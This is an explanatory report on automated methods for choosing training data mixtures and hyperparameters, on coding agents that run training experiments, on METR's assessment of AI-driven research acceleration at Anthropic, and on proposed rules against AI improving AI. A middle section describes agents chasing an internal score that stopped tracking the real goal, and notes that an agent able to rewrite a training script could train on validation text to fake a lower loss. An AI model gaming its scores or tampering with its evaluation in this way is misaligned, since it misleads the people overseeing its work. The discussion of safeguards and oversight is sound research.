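Short training lowers scores more in mathematics and code than in general language tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, measured this at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They drew 96 random mixtures of seven datasets and, as references, trained a model of 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of each. They then trained models of the same size on only 2 billion tokens each, as a search would to save compute. The briefly trained models reached 98% of the references' scores on general tasks, 76% on code and 57% on mathematics.

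The short runs put the mixtures in nearly the right order for mathematics, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For general tasks the correlation was only 0.12, perhaps because general scores hardly differ between mixtures, so their order is mostly noise. The average over general tasks, code and mathematics was 0.53. But a search has to separate the good mixtures from each other, and among the best quarter the correlation for mathematics fell to −0.20. The short runs showed that more mathematical text helps with mathematics, but they could not identify the best of the mixtures that already had plenty.

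Li and colleagues' remedy, DeMix, trains a few models for longer and averages their weights. They first train a base model on 50 billion tokens of general text. They then train seven component models from that base, one for each dataset, each on 30 billion tokens that are half general text and half that dataset. To imitate a model trained on 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, DeMix adds 60% of each weight in the web component, 30% of the matching weight in the code component and 10% of the matching weight in the mathematics component. If those three weights are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.52. Each new candidate needs no further training, so testing it takes only as long as running the benchmarks.

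Merging works only because the components stay close to their common base. Training moved the weights by about 10% by Li and colleagues' measure, and at that distance the changes from separate datasets roughly add up. The merged proxies reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 with 211 billion training tokens in total, about a sixth of the 1,344 billion that conventional proxies needed to reach 0.82. The reduction was only about threefold when Li and colleagues divided the same data into 15 categories, because DeMix needs a component for each one. With those categories, DeMix reached 0.80 with 151 billion tokens, while conventional proxies reached 0.81 with 448 billion.

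Compared with a mixture of equal shares, the best version of DeMix raised the 1.7-billion-weight model's average from 18.3% to 22.5% on code and from 9.6% to 15.8% on mathematics, but lowered it from 59.0% to 58.8% on general tasks. With 8 billion weights, DeMix's mixtures again had the best average rank. During the search, Li and colleagues scored the merged models on benchmarks from the same three areas as the final comparison, which probably favours DeMix over a method that minimizes loss.

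*MergeMix* (2026) applies a similar technique to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction training. A mixture found with an 8-billion-weight model worked at 16 billion weights and beat a hand-tuned mixture. The target model was only twice the size of the proxy, compared with a thousand times in RegMix.

### Searching by gradient and by causal estimate

FastMix, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, trains one proxy where RegMix trains 512. Like DoReMi's proxy, it draws text equally from every source and weights the losses by the shares, which on average has the same effect as drawing text in those shares. The shares then enter the calculation as ordinary numbers, and the program can adjust them by gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights. After a step of training, the rule for source i is

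change in validation loss per unit of share i = −η × (g_val · g_i)

where η is the learning rate, g_val lists how the loss on held-out text responds to each weight, and g_i does the same for the training loss on source i. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Suppose a model has two weights and g_val is (2, 1). If web text gives (1, 1), the product is 3, so training on web text lowers the held-out loss and the program raises its share. If code gives (−1, 1), the product is −1 and the share of code falls.

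FastMix used a 1-million-weight proxy to find a mixture of data from the Pile for a target model with 1 billion weights and 25 billion training tokens. The target averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, against 47.2 for RegMix and 47.5 for CLIMB, a 2025 successor to RegMix that narrows its search in rounds. FastMix took 1.3 GPU-hours, CLIMB 71.9 and RegMix 720.5. The RegMix figure is nearly three times what the half hour per proxy in the RegMix-D study would imply, so the claimed 550-fold speed-up depends partly on how RegMix was run. The proxy was also far smaller than the 500 million weights that Tan and colleagues recommend for industrial data.

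Tan and colleagues then used FastMix for fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. The proxy had about 1.5 billion weights and the target 7 billion. FastMix's mixture averaged 65.4 on four benchmarks of mathematics, code and science, and CLIMB's averaged 59.9. But the researchers could run only 64 proxies for each of the older methods, which put those methods at a disadvantage.

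*CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also works on fine-tuning, but it tries to solve a different problem, which is that a mixture that suits one pool of examples may not suit the next. The researchers trained a half-billion-weight model 512 times, each time drawing a pool of candidate examples, measuring its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and choosing a random mixture from it. They predicted each run's score and mixture shares from the pool's measurements alone, then subtracted those predictions from the actual values. By comparing what was left of the scores with what was left of the shares, they estimated how raising each share affects the score for a given kind of pool. Economists use the same procedure to separate a policy's effect from the circumstances in which it was adopted.

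Tang and colleagues used the estimates to pick a mixture for a 7-billion-weight model from a new pool of 800,000 examples. The model averaged 62.28 on the main tasks with this mixture, against 60.02 with equal shares. A version of the method that didn't use the pool's measurements scored 61.30, so the causal part of the method accounted for about one point of the 2.3-point gain.

### Comparisons that simple shares win

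Several teams have tested methods they did not invent, and learned mixtures sometimes lose to simple or existing ones.

| Test | Equal or existing shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 1.7 billion weights, average rank against 96 reference models, lower is better (Li and colleagues) | Equal: 36.67 | RegMix with 112 briefly trained proxies: 38.00 |
| Pretraining, loss on mathematics problems after the largest run, lower is better (*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025)) | The shares used for OLMo: 1.18 | DoReMi: 1.47 |
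| Fine-tuning at 4 billion weights on 20,000 examples with long reasoning, average score (Tang and colleagues) | Equal: 63.80 | DoReMi: 62.00; RegMix: 61.40 |
| Fine-tuning at 7 billion weights, average score on tasks outside the search (Tang and colleagues) | Equal: 49.55 | All lower |

The comparison with OLMo, an earlier open model from the same family as Olmo 3, is the broadest, covering six amounts of training computation, the largest 50 times the smallest. At each amount, OLMo's mixture gave a lower loss than DoReMi's on four of five benchmarks, and DoReMi was ahead only on translation. The widest gaps were in mathematics and programming. DoReMi's result also depended heavily on its starting point. A second DoReMi mixture, labelled "uniform", apparently because its reference model trained on equal shares, had a loss of 2.42 on the mathematics problems.

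These results are weaker evidence against the older methods than they appear. Each team was promoting its own method and had little reason to tune its competitors'. In Li and colleagues' test, RegMix's average rank improved from 38.00 to 28.00 when it used half as many proxies and trained each four times as long, which doubled the total budget. DoReMi and RegMix were designed for pretraining, but Tang and colleagues used them for fine-tuning. These reasons explain the last row of the table less well, because Tang and colleagues' own method lost there too. Its learned mixture suited the tasks it was scored on, but equal shares did better on the others.

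### Learning rates and µTransfer

Developers have a theory for converting a small model's best learning rate into a large model's. In an ordinary set-up, the best learning rate changes with the network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next, so a value tuned on a narrow proxy can be badly wrong for a wide target. Yang and Hu's µP scheme specifies how the starting weights and the learning rate should change with width. In 2022, Yang and colleagues used it to build µTransfer, a method of tuning on a small model and then converting the result for a large one.

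Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. The starting weights are random, so many of the terms cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. A network four times as wide therefore needs starting weights half as large to keep its sums the same size. The effects of training steps add up instead of cancelling, because common optimizers move every weight by roughly the learning rate in the direction that helps. The change in the sum therefore grows in proportion to the width, so a network four times as wide needs a quarter of the learning rate on those weights.

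*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) gives an example with image models. The search on a proxy of width 128 chose a learning rate of 0.0028. For a network of width 768, six times as wide, µP lowers this to about 0.00047 for the large weight matrices inside the network and keeps 0.0028 for some smaller groups of weights. With these corrections, networks train more and more alike as they get wider, and the best setting on the small network stays close to the best on the large one. The reason is still partly a conjecture. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports the leading explanation, that very wide networks under µP still learn useful internal features of the data and do not stay near their starting point.

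*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration, which is now several years old. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, about 170 times as large. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining run. The method covers learning rates, starting weights, momentum, dropout and weight decay, but not necessarily architecture, batch size or length of training.

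Researchers have since worked on those gaps:

- *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the conversion rules to depth and batch size, and shows that the best settings do not carry over unadjusted to a longer run.
- *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the learning rate carries across width in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Longer runs still need smaller rates, and the paper adjusts for this with a cube-root rule. On that rule, a run eight times as long would use half the peak rate.
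- *Weight Scale Rebalancing* found that µP matched a rival scheme on three image models about as deep as the proxy, but trained a much deeper one poorly.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit appears mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

µTransfer saves developers from tuning at full size. It cannot make the target better than a full-size search over the same settings would have made it, and the same limit applies to a proxy search for the data mixture.

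### How developers choose mixtures in practice

In most published accounts, teams combine a few large experiments with human judgment. Li and colleagues describe the usual approach at language-model teams as training mid-sized models, for example with 8 billion weights and 100 billion tokens each, on a limited number of mixtures. They cite Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as an example. Each run takes so much compute that a team can compare only a few mixtures, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

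The developers of Olmo 3 went further towards automation. Like RegMix, *Olmix* trains many proxies and fits a regression to their results. Much of the work went into configuring the search, including how many proxies to train and how to handle sources with too little text, and into dealing with changes to the sources during development, each of which could make the previous mixture obsolete. Olmix therefore includes ways of reusing an old mixture, which take varying amounts of compute, so that the team does not have to repeat the entire search.

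Tan and colleagues at Tencent found that automatic safeguards were less reliable than limits set by people. Searches tend to put nearly all the weight on one or two data sources. A mathematical penalty against this worked on clean academic data but did little on industrial data, where the most robust solution was a fixed cap, such as allowing no source to exceed three times its original size. FastMix also failed outright when its validation examples were much shorter than the training text, until engineers joined the short examples together.

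Li and colleagues had to clean the data and sort it into seven categories before DeMix could run. They report that practical recipes avoid very fine categories because a search cannot reliably estimate the effect of a source with a tiny share. So in production too, people define the search and the software chooses a short list of numbers. These accounts cover models of up to 32 billion weights, and practice at the companies with the largest models may differ.

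### The size of the gain and whether it compounds

Reported gains depend heavily on the baseline. DoReMi gained 6.5 points over the Pile's default shares, but RegMix barely beat web text alone in tests by Liu and colleagues. FastMix gained one point over RegMix, and CausalMix gained 2.3 points over equal shares on its main tasks but lost on the others. Mathematics and code are the exception. In mathematics, DeMix gained six points over equal shares, an increase of nearly two thirds.

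The gain can look more impressive when measured as computation saved. DoReMi's 2.6-fold speed-up was like having 2.6 times as much computation, or about 1.4 doublings. A developer whose data mixture is already good would gain much less.

Repeating the search soon stops helping. The second round of DoReMi improved the mixture for GLaM's eight sources, raising the share of filtered web pages from 44% to 51% and cutting Wikipedia's from 9% to 5%. In the third round no share changed by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and Xie and colleagues stopped there.

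This is what one would expect from a fixed search space. Once a search has come close to the best mixture of the available sources, later searches can only find it again. Suppose a good mixture makes a model 5% better. If five generations of models each gained another 5%, the last would be 28% better than the starting point. But if all five draw on the same sources and the best mixture stays roughly the same, the total gain remains about 5%. A better target model does not improve the search, since the proxies start from random weights each time. New sources can add gains, but those gains come from the data that people have found or made.

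The effect could grow in two ways. First, developers can use the computation they save to train a larger model, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss energy use. Second, some methods now use an existing language model to judge the training data. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* replaces experiments that need a lot of computation with a language model's estimates of how useful each source is, and CausalMix takes two of its three measurements of the pool from an 8-billion-weight model. With such methods, a better language model might choose a better mixture for its successor, though still only from the sources people supplied.

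## What changes when a language model designs the recipe?

DoReMi and RegMix set a few numbers that people listed in advance. A language model can do more, depending on what its users allow it to propose. In some systems it only suggests the next value to try for a listed setting. In others it rewrites the training program or chooses which experiments to run. All of these systems use AutoML's basic cycle of proposing a candidate, testing it and using the score to propose another. They differ mainly in the size of the search space and who can change it.

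### Suggesting values from a fixed list

A language model can replace the surrogate in Bayesian optimization without changing the rest of the search. A script writes a prompt containing the settings, their allowed ranges and the results so far. The language model outputs the next values to try, and the script runs that trial and adds its score to the prompt.

A language model should help most at the start of a search. A surrogate can't make useful predictions until it has results from some trials, so the search usually begins with random ones. Suppose the learning rate may lie anywhere from 0.000001 to 1, which spans six factors of ten, and good values fill only one of them. If the program samples the six evenly, five random trials will all miss about 40% of the time. A language model trained on many published recipes can probably suggest a value in the right region on its first try. Its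 advantage should shrink as results come in, because the surrogate learns from measurements of the network being tuned. The surrogate also gives an uncertainty for every prediction, which is a more dependable guide than a language model's stated confidence.

Neither procedure can choose anything outside the list. The best of the 230,230 mixtures in the earlier example is the same under either procedure, and a good procedure only reduces the number of trials needed to get close to it.

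### Editing the training program

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) tries to improve how a small language model trains.

The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes three files. The first downloads the data and prepares the tokenizer. Nobody edits this file, so that experiments remain comparable. The second contains the network and its training procedure, and is the only file the agent edits. The third contains a person's plain-English instructions to the agent. According to Karpathy's announcement, as quoted by Garry's List, the agent can improve the network's architecture, the optimizer and all the hyperparameters, among other things.

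In each cycle the agent changes the training file, and the new version trains a model for exactly five minutes. A fixed routine then measures the loss on validation text, which the model should not have trained on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the earlier version. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* gives a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

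The score is validation loss in bits per byte. Loss per token would be misleading if the agent changed the vocabulary, because longer tokens are harder to guess. Suppose network A has a loss of 6 bits per token on tokens that average 4 bytes, and network B has a loss of 7 bits per token on tokens that average 5 bytes. B looks worse per token, but its loss is 1.4 bits per byte and A's is 1.5, so B predicts the text better.

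The five-minute limit also affects which changes win. A network that takes twice as long per step gets half as many steps, so a larger network has to learn enough from each step to make up for that. Changes that help only late in training will tend to lose, as in any search that relies on short proxy runs.

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, a success rate of just under 3%. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take about 58 hours, so either the two days is rounded or some runs were shorter. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster.

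The test on the larger model matters because the rule for keeping changes can easily accept useless ones. Two runs of identical code usually end with slightly different losses, so a change that does nothing can beat the previous score by luck. Over 700 attempts, some of these changes will be kept, but their apparent gains should not carry over to another model. The 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, so it doesn't show how many of them helped.

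That gain is equivalent to about a tenth more computation. It is small compared with DoReMi's 2.6-fold speed-up, although the two started from different baselines. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19% performance gain on a model for internal company data after 37 experiments overnight, but outsiders would find this hard to check because the data is private.

Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to work this way. He described many agents tuning small models together and working to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with people contributing if they wish. RegMix uses proxy models in the same way, but to choose data shares instead of code changes. Karpathy acknowledged that his agent worked on only 630 lines of code and that the code for training a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer, but he called the remaining work "just engineering".

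### Is autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML?

Some critics told Karpathy that he had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, which Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. They have a point about the cycle of proposal, trial and score, which AutoML also uses. Zoph and Le had already trained a neural network to propose designs for other networks in 2017. According to Kahn, the main difference is where the proposals come from. AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what might work.

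Karpathy replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and has access to the internet. He is right that his agent can propose a wider range of changes. If an engineer sets up a Bayesian optimizer to search over the learning rate, the width and the number of layers, it will never add a second kind of layer, but an agent that edits the program can write one.

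The agent may not have used the extra options it had. If most of the 20 successful changes were new values for ordinary settings, an older tool might have found them given the same computer and two days. Kahn does not report such a comparison, so we cannot conclude from the 11% that a language model searches better than the older methods.

Other evidence on code-editing systems is mixed. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model edits programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve found a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, which nobody could have put on a list of options beforehand. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small model's training, even with detailed hints. Those agents are more than a year old, so the result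 is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### Choosing the experiments

Shi and colleagues at Amazon let agents decide what to try as well as how to code it. Their system works on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They entered it in Nvidia's Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, in which contestants start from the same open model and improve its score on logic puzzles that require it to work out a hidden rule and apply it. The model has 30 billion weights, roughly 240 times as many as the models in most earlier public demonstrations of autonomous machine-learning research.

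People first wrote and checked a starting folder containing the model, the data pipeline, and the code for training and evaluation. In each round, the system copies this folder for eight identical agents. One agent reruns the baseline to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven explore different directions, such as the data mixture, the training schedule or the filters. They edit code and data, launch training jobs, fix failures and record their results. A collector agent then summarizes the round, and another agent, which Shi and colleagues call the meta agent, writes the search policy for the next one, choosing which directions to pursue, which to abandon and which settings to start from. The meta agent works under a set of rules that it cannot edit.

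A winning recipe never replaces the starting folder, so the system can measure every recipe against the same baseline. An earlier version imitated a human research team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation. Shi and colleagues abandoned it because uncontrolled differences accumulated as the agents built on each other's unfinished work.

The system ran for four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention after the starting folder was complete.

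| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Recipe written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Training schedule, optimizer settings, number of weights to adjust |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining the improvements and measuring chance variation |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Fitting the equation puzzles, which looked weakest |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle, new rule for choosing the final model |

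The system's final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026, one point behind the best human entry, which scored 0.87. The system had improved on the starting recipe by six points.

Seven exploring agents over four rounds had 28 slots for new ideas, while RegMix used 512 proxies. Twenty-eight random draws would have about a 25% chance of including a recipe from the best 1%. When each trial means post-training a 30-billion-weight model, a search depends much more on the quality of its guesses, so a language model's knowledge of earlier work should be most useful there.

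Shi and colleagues argue that their system differs in kind from hyperparameter search because it changes the recipe's code and data, not coordinates in a predefined space. They say, for example, that a search over a fixed grid could not express one of its changes to the data mixture, which increased the use of certain training examples. But RegMix also changes data mixtures, and it could have raised the share of one type of puzzle if someone had listed the types as sources. Writing new training examples or inventing a new rule for choosing the final model supports their argument better, because no list of shares contains such options.

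The evidence comes from one run on one model and one contest. By the second round, chance variation was large enough that the agents could no longer trust small gains on the internal score, so the last two one-point gains on the leaderboard may be partly due to luck. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but they had no human result for comparison, so those runs show only that the software can complete the process at those sizes.

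*EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that did similar work on a small scale, post-training a Google model with 4 billion weights to answer GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The first trained model copied the instruction from the prompt instead of answering. The agent saw this in a test on 20 questions, changed the format of the training examples and tried again. The final model scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the agent fixed a broken recipe but did not produce a strong model.

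Each of these systems controlled only part of a training recipe. Autoresearch could alter the architecture and the optimizer, but not the data preparation. The Amazon system could alter the data and the post-training method, but it started from a finished pretrained model. A developer that combined the two sets of permissions would give an AI system control of nearly the whole recipe.

### When the score stops measuring the goal

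Any search can raise its score without achieving what its users want. In the third round of the Amazon run, for example, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles because the internal score for them had been stuck at about 0.65. They raised it as high as 0.82, and the overall internal score reached a record 0.93, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Training less on equation puzzles then lowered the internal score for them without making the leaderboard score worse.

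In response, the meta agent changed the policy for the fourth round, telling the other agents to look for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. Shi and colleagues consider this more important than the contest result because the software had revised its own standard of evidence.

However, people had already written rules directing the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the two scores for calibration. The new policy was a sensible application of those rules, and a person might have drawn the same conclusion from the same table. Shi and colleagues also call the leaderboard score "held-out", but the system had used it to guide its decisions for four rounds. Contestants in such a competition can do the same, so the ranking is fairer than this mislabeling suggests, but only new puzzles would show how much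 of the gain was real.

Code editing allows new kinds of failure. RegMix can only change the shares, so the worst it is likely to do is put too much web text in the corpus. A program that can rewrite a training script could train on the validation text, which would lower the measured loss while the model learned little that was useful.

The designers of these systems therefore try to keep the scoring out of the agent's reach. Karpathy put the evaluation code in the file that nobody edits. He also wrote instructions listing what the agent should not change, but these work only if the agent follows them. The Amazon team went further with the meta agent, which cannot write to its rules even if it disregards its instructions.

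### What METR found at Anthropic

Published systems are a limited guide to what the largest developers do with unreleased models. The most detailed outside account is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR staff examined research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees, and Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staffing figures and surveys. They did not ask to use the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

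Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results software or another model can grade. The team said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method. With other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted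 the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026, with other causes playing a large role in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

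Employees told METR that the gains came mainly from AI helping people, with early signs of more autonomous work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them. The agents in Amazon's A-Evolve-Training did that work without a researcher, so METR's figure mostly reflects less autonomous work, though on a much larger scale.

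In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than a factor of two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research might only go about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to preparing experiments and half to waiting for training runs. If AI made the preparation 12 times faster, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, which is a speedup of less than two.

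There are also good reasons to doubt the estimates themselves. METR (2026) notes that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

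Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, which gives some reason to trust its judgment, although AI companies do give it free use of their models.

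The figure of two matters partly because Anthropic had used it in public. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The reviewers in METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

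Some readers drew much stronger conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that progress on gradable tasks will carry over to the rest of research, such as deciding which problem to work on. METR says this assumption might lead it to overstate the acceleration. It also lists reasons it might be understating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

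### Who writes the search space, and does the searcher improve?

RegMix and the systems in this section all use test results to improve a model's training. They differ in who defines the candidates, whether new kinds of candidate can appear during the search, and what happens to the resulting model.

| System | Who defines the candidates | Can new kinds appear? | What the search improves |
|---|---|---|---|
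| RegMix | People, who list 17 sources | No | A target model that takes no part in later searches |
| Language model suggesting values | People, who list settings and ranges | No | Whatever model the developer is tuning |
| Autoresearch | The agent, within one file | Yes, any code that runs | A small model separate from the agent |
| A-Evolve-Training | Agents, starting from a folder that people checked | Yes, in every round | A puzzle-solving model |
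| Research at Anthropic | Staff, with help from Claude | Yes | Later Claude models, which then help with research |

A fixed search space is one limit on repeated gains, and it stopped DoReMi after two rounds. An agent that can write new code or new training examples avoids this limit because it can keep expanding its search space, though it may still run out of good ideas.

Autoresearch and the Amazon system still lack the last step towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent improves a different and much less capable model, so the agent is no better at research after 700 experiments than before the first. Shi and colleagues do not report using their puzzle-solving model as one of the agents. A developer could add that step without changing the search software, by having the same agent work on training its successor. Someone who inspected only the code might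 not notice the difference.

At Anthropic, Claude helps staff build the next Claude, which then helps them more. How quickly this cycle speeds up depends on the parts that AI cannot shorten. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build and each model makes its successor 20% quicker to build. The next three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If every part of the work kept speeding up at this rate, any number of generations would fit within 60 months. But if every cycle included a three-month training run that AI could not shorten, no generation could take less than three months.

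METR looked for such limits in algorithms, computation and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as new information arrived, and it says it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that assessment.

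## What do proposed restrictions say about this kind of search?

None of the main proposals to restrict AI systems that improve AI appears to exempt AutoML or hyperparameter search. Several apply only to the most capable models or to AI that works without people, so they would not restrict DoReMi or RegMix anyway. Others are worded broadly enough to cover a proxy model with a million weights. None of the proposals appears to have become law by the start of December 2026.

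DoReMi and RegMix are useful test cases because they are close to ordinary engineering. Karpathy's autoresearch agent, which rewrites a training program, can be used to check whether a rule covers the systems that worry people more.

### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes four conditions for preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, one of which is "No AIs improving AIs". Under this condition, no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot could still correct typos or write trivial functions, but a developer could not have a language model train itself by optimizing its own parameters.

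In October 2024, the critic who expected this condition to be either too unpopular or too weak used hyperparameter search to show that its boundary is blurry. The critic thought the condition should not cover a trivial function, such as one that runs a search in Weights & Biases, a common tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. But programmers often have an AI assistant draft a function that they could have written themselves more slowly, then edit the draft, and it is unclear how much time the assistant has to save before its contribution becomes major. The critic also expected AI companies to resist the rule as hard as they could, since it would hinder the research that is their main business.

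The drafters replied that limiting the rule to "found systems", the products of mathematical optimization, makes it less burdensome because it spares most harmless software. A follow-up comment pointed out that the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system also come from optimization, so under that definition the rule would still be fairly onerous.

The reply makes the rule less burdensome but does not settle the critic's example. A search function is ordinary code, but the assistant that wrote it is a found system. A regulator would have to find out who wrote the function and decide whether writing it was a major contribution, which was the critic's original question.

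The definition also divides search methods oddly. Proxy models are found systems, and so is RegMix's LightGBM regression, because an algorithm fitted its trees to the proxies' losses. A hand-written grid search is not a found system, but it trains a network for every combination it tries, and each of those networks is one. The plan would therefore not restrict the script, but it might restrict the networks that the script trains and compares.

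One could argue that a proxy has no role in research because people only measure it, just as a scale model tested in a wind tunnel does not design the aircraft. This argument fits RegMix's proxies well, since each one trains on a mixture that someone else drew and contributes only a loss. It fits LightGBM less well because its predictions determine which mixtures go into the final average. The drafters' wording does not settle whether measuring a system gives it a role.

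If a proxy does have a role, the regulator must still decide whether the role is major, which depends on how it is measured. The 22 numbers that DoReMi's software set appear to have sped up training much more than the 20 changes that Karpathy's autoresearch agent found and coded. DoReMi therefore had the larger role if the regulator measures the effect on the finished model, but the agent did if the regulator measures how much of the design work the software did. A rule based on effect could forbid DoReMi and allow autoresearch, the opposite of what most people who fear runaway AI would want.

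### Human approval as the dividing line

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". They set no minimum size for the improvement and did not limit the rule to systems found by search. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

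DoReMi and RegMix pass under any ordinary reading, because people choose the data sources, start the search, look at the resulting shares and decide whether to train the target model on that mixture. Online RegMix-D is a less clear case, because people approve the procedure but not the new mixtures it produces during training.

The agents are harder still to judge under the red line. Karpathy left his running for two days, and Amazon's researchers left theirs for several weeks after preparing a starting folder. If starting a system counts as approval and preparing its files counts as assistance, both comply. But a rule that required approval of every change would also stop DoReMi, whose program adjusts the shares at each of the proxy's 200,000 training steps. A developer could instead have someone approve each recipe before using it to train a large model. This would allow DoReMi and still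 require human approval before an agent's work shaped its successor. The red line could mean this, but the scientists did not specify it.

Clymer and colleagues tried to make the concern more precise at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They recommend four safeguards for developers whose agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development, including a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tools to detect agents that misuse computing power. A developer reaches their first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has reached that point if going without the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

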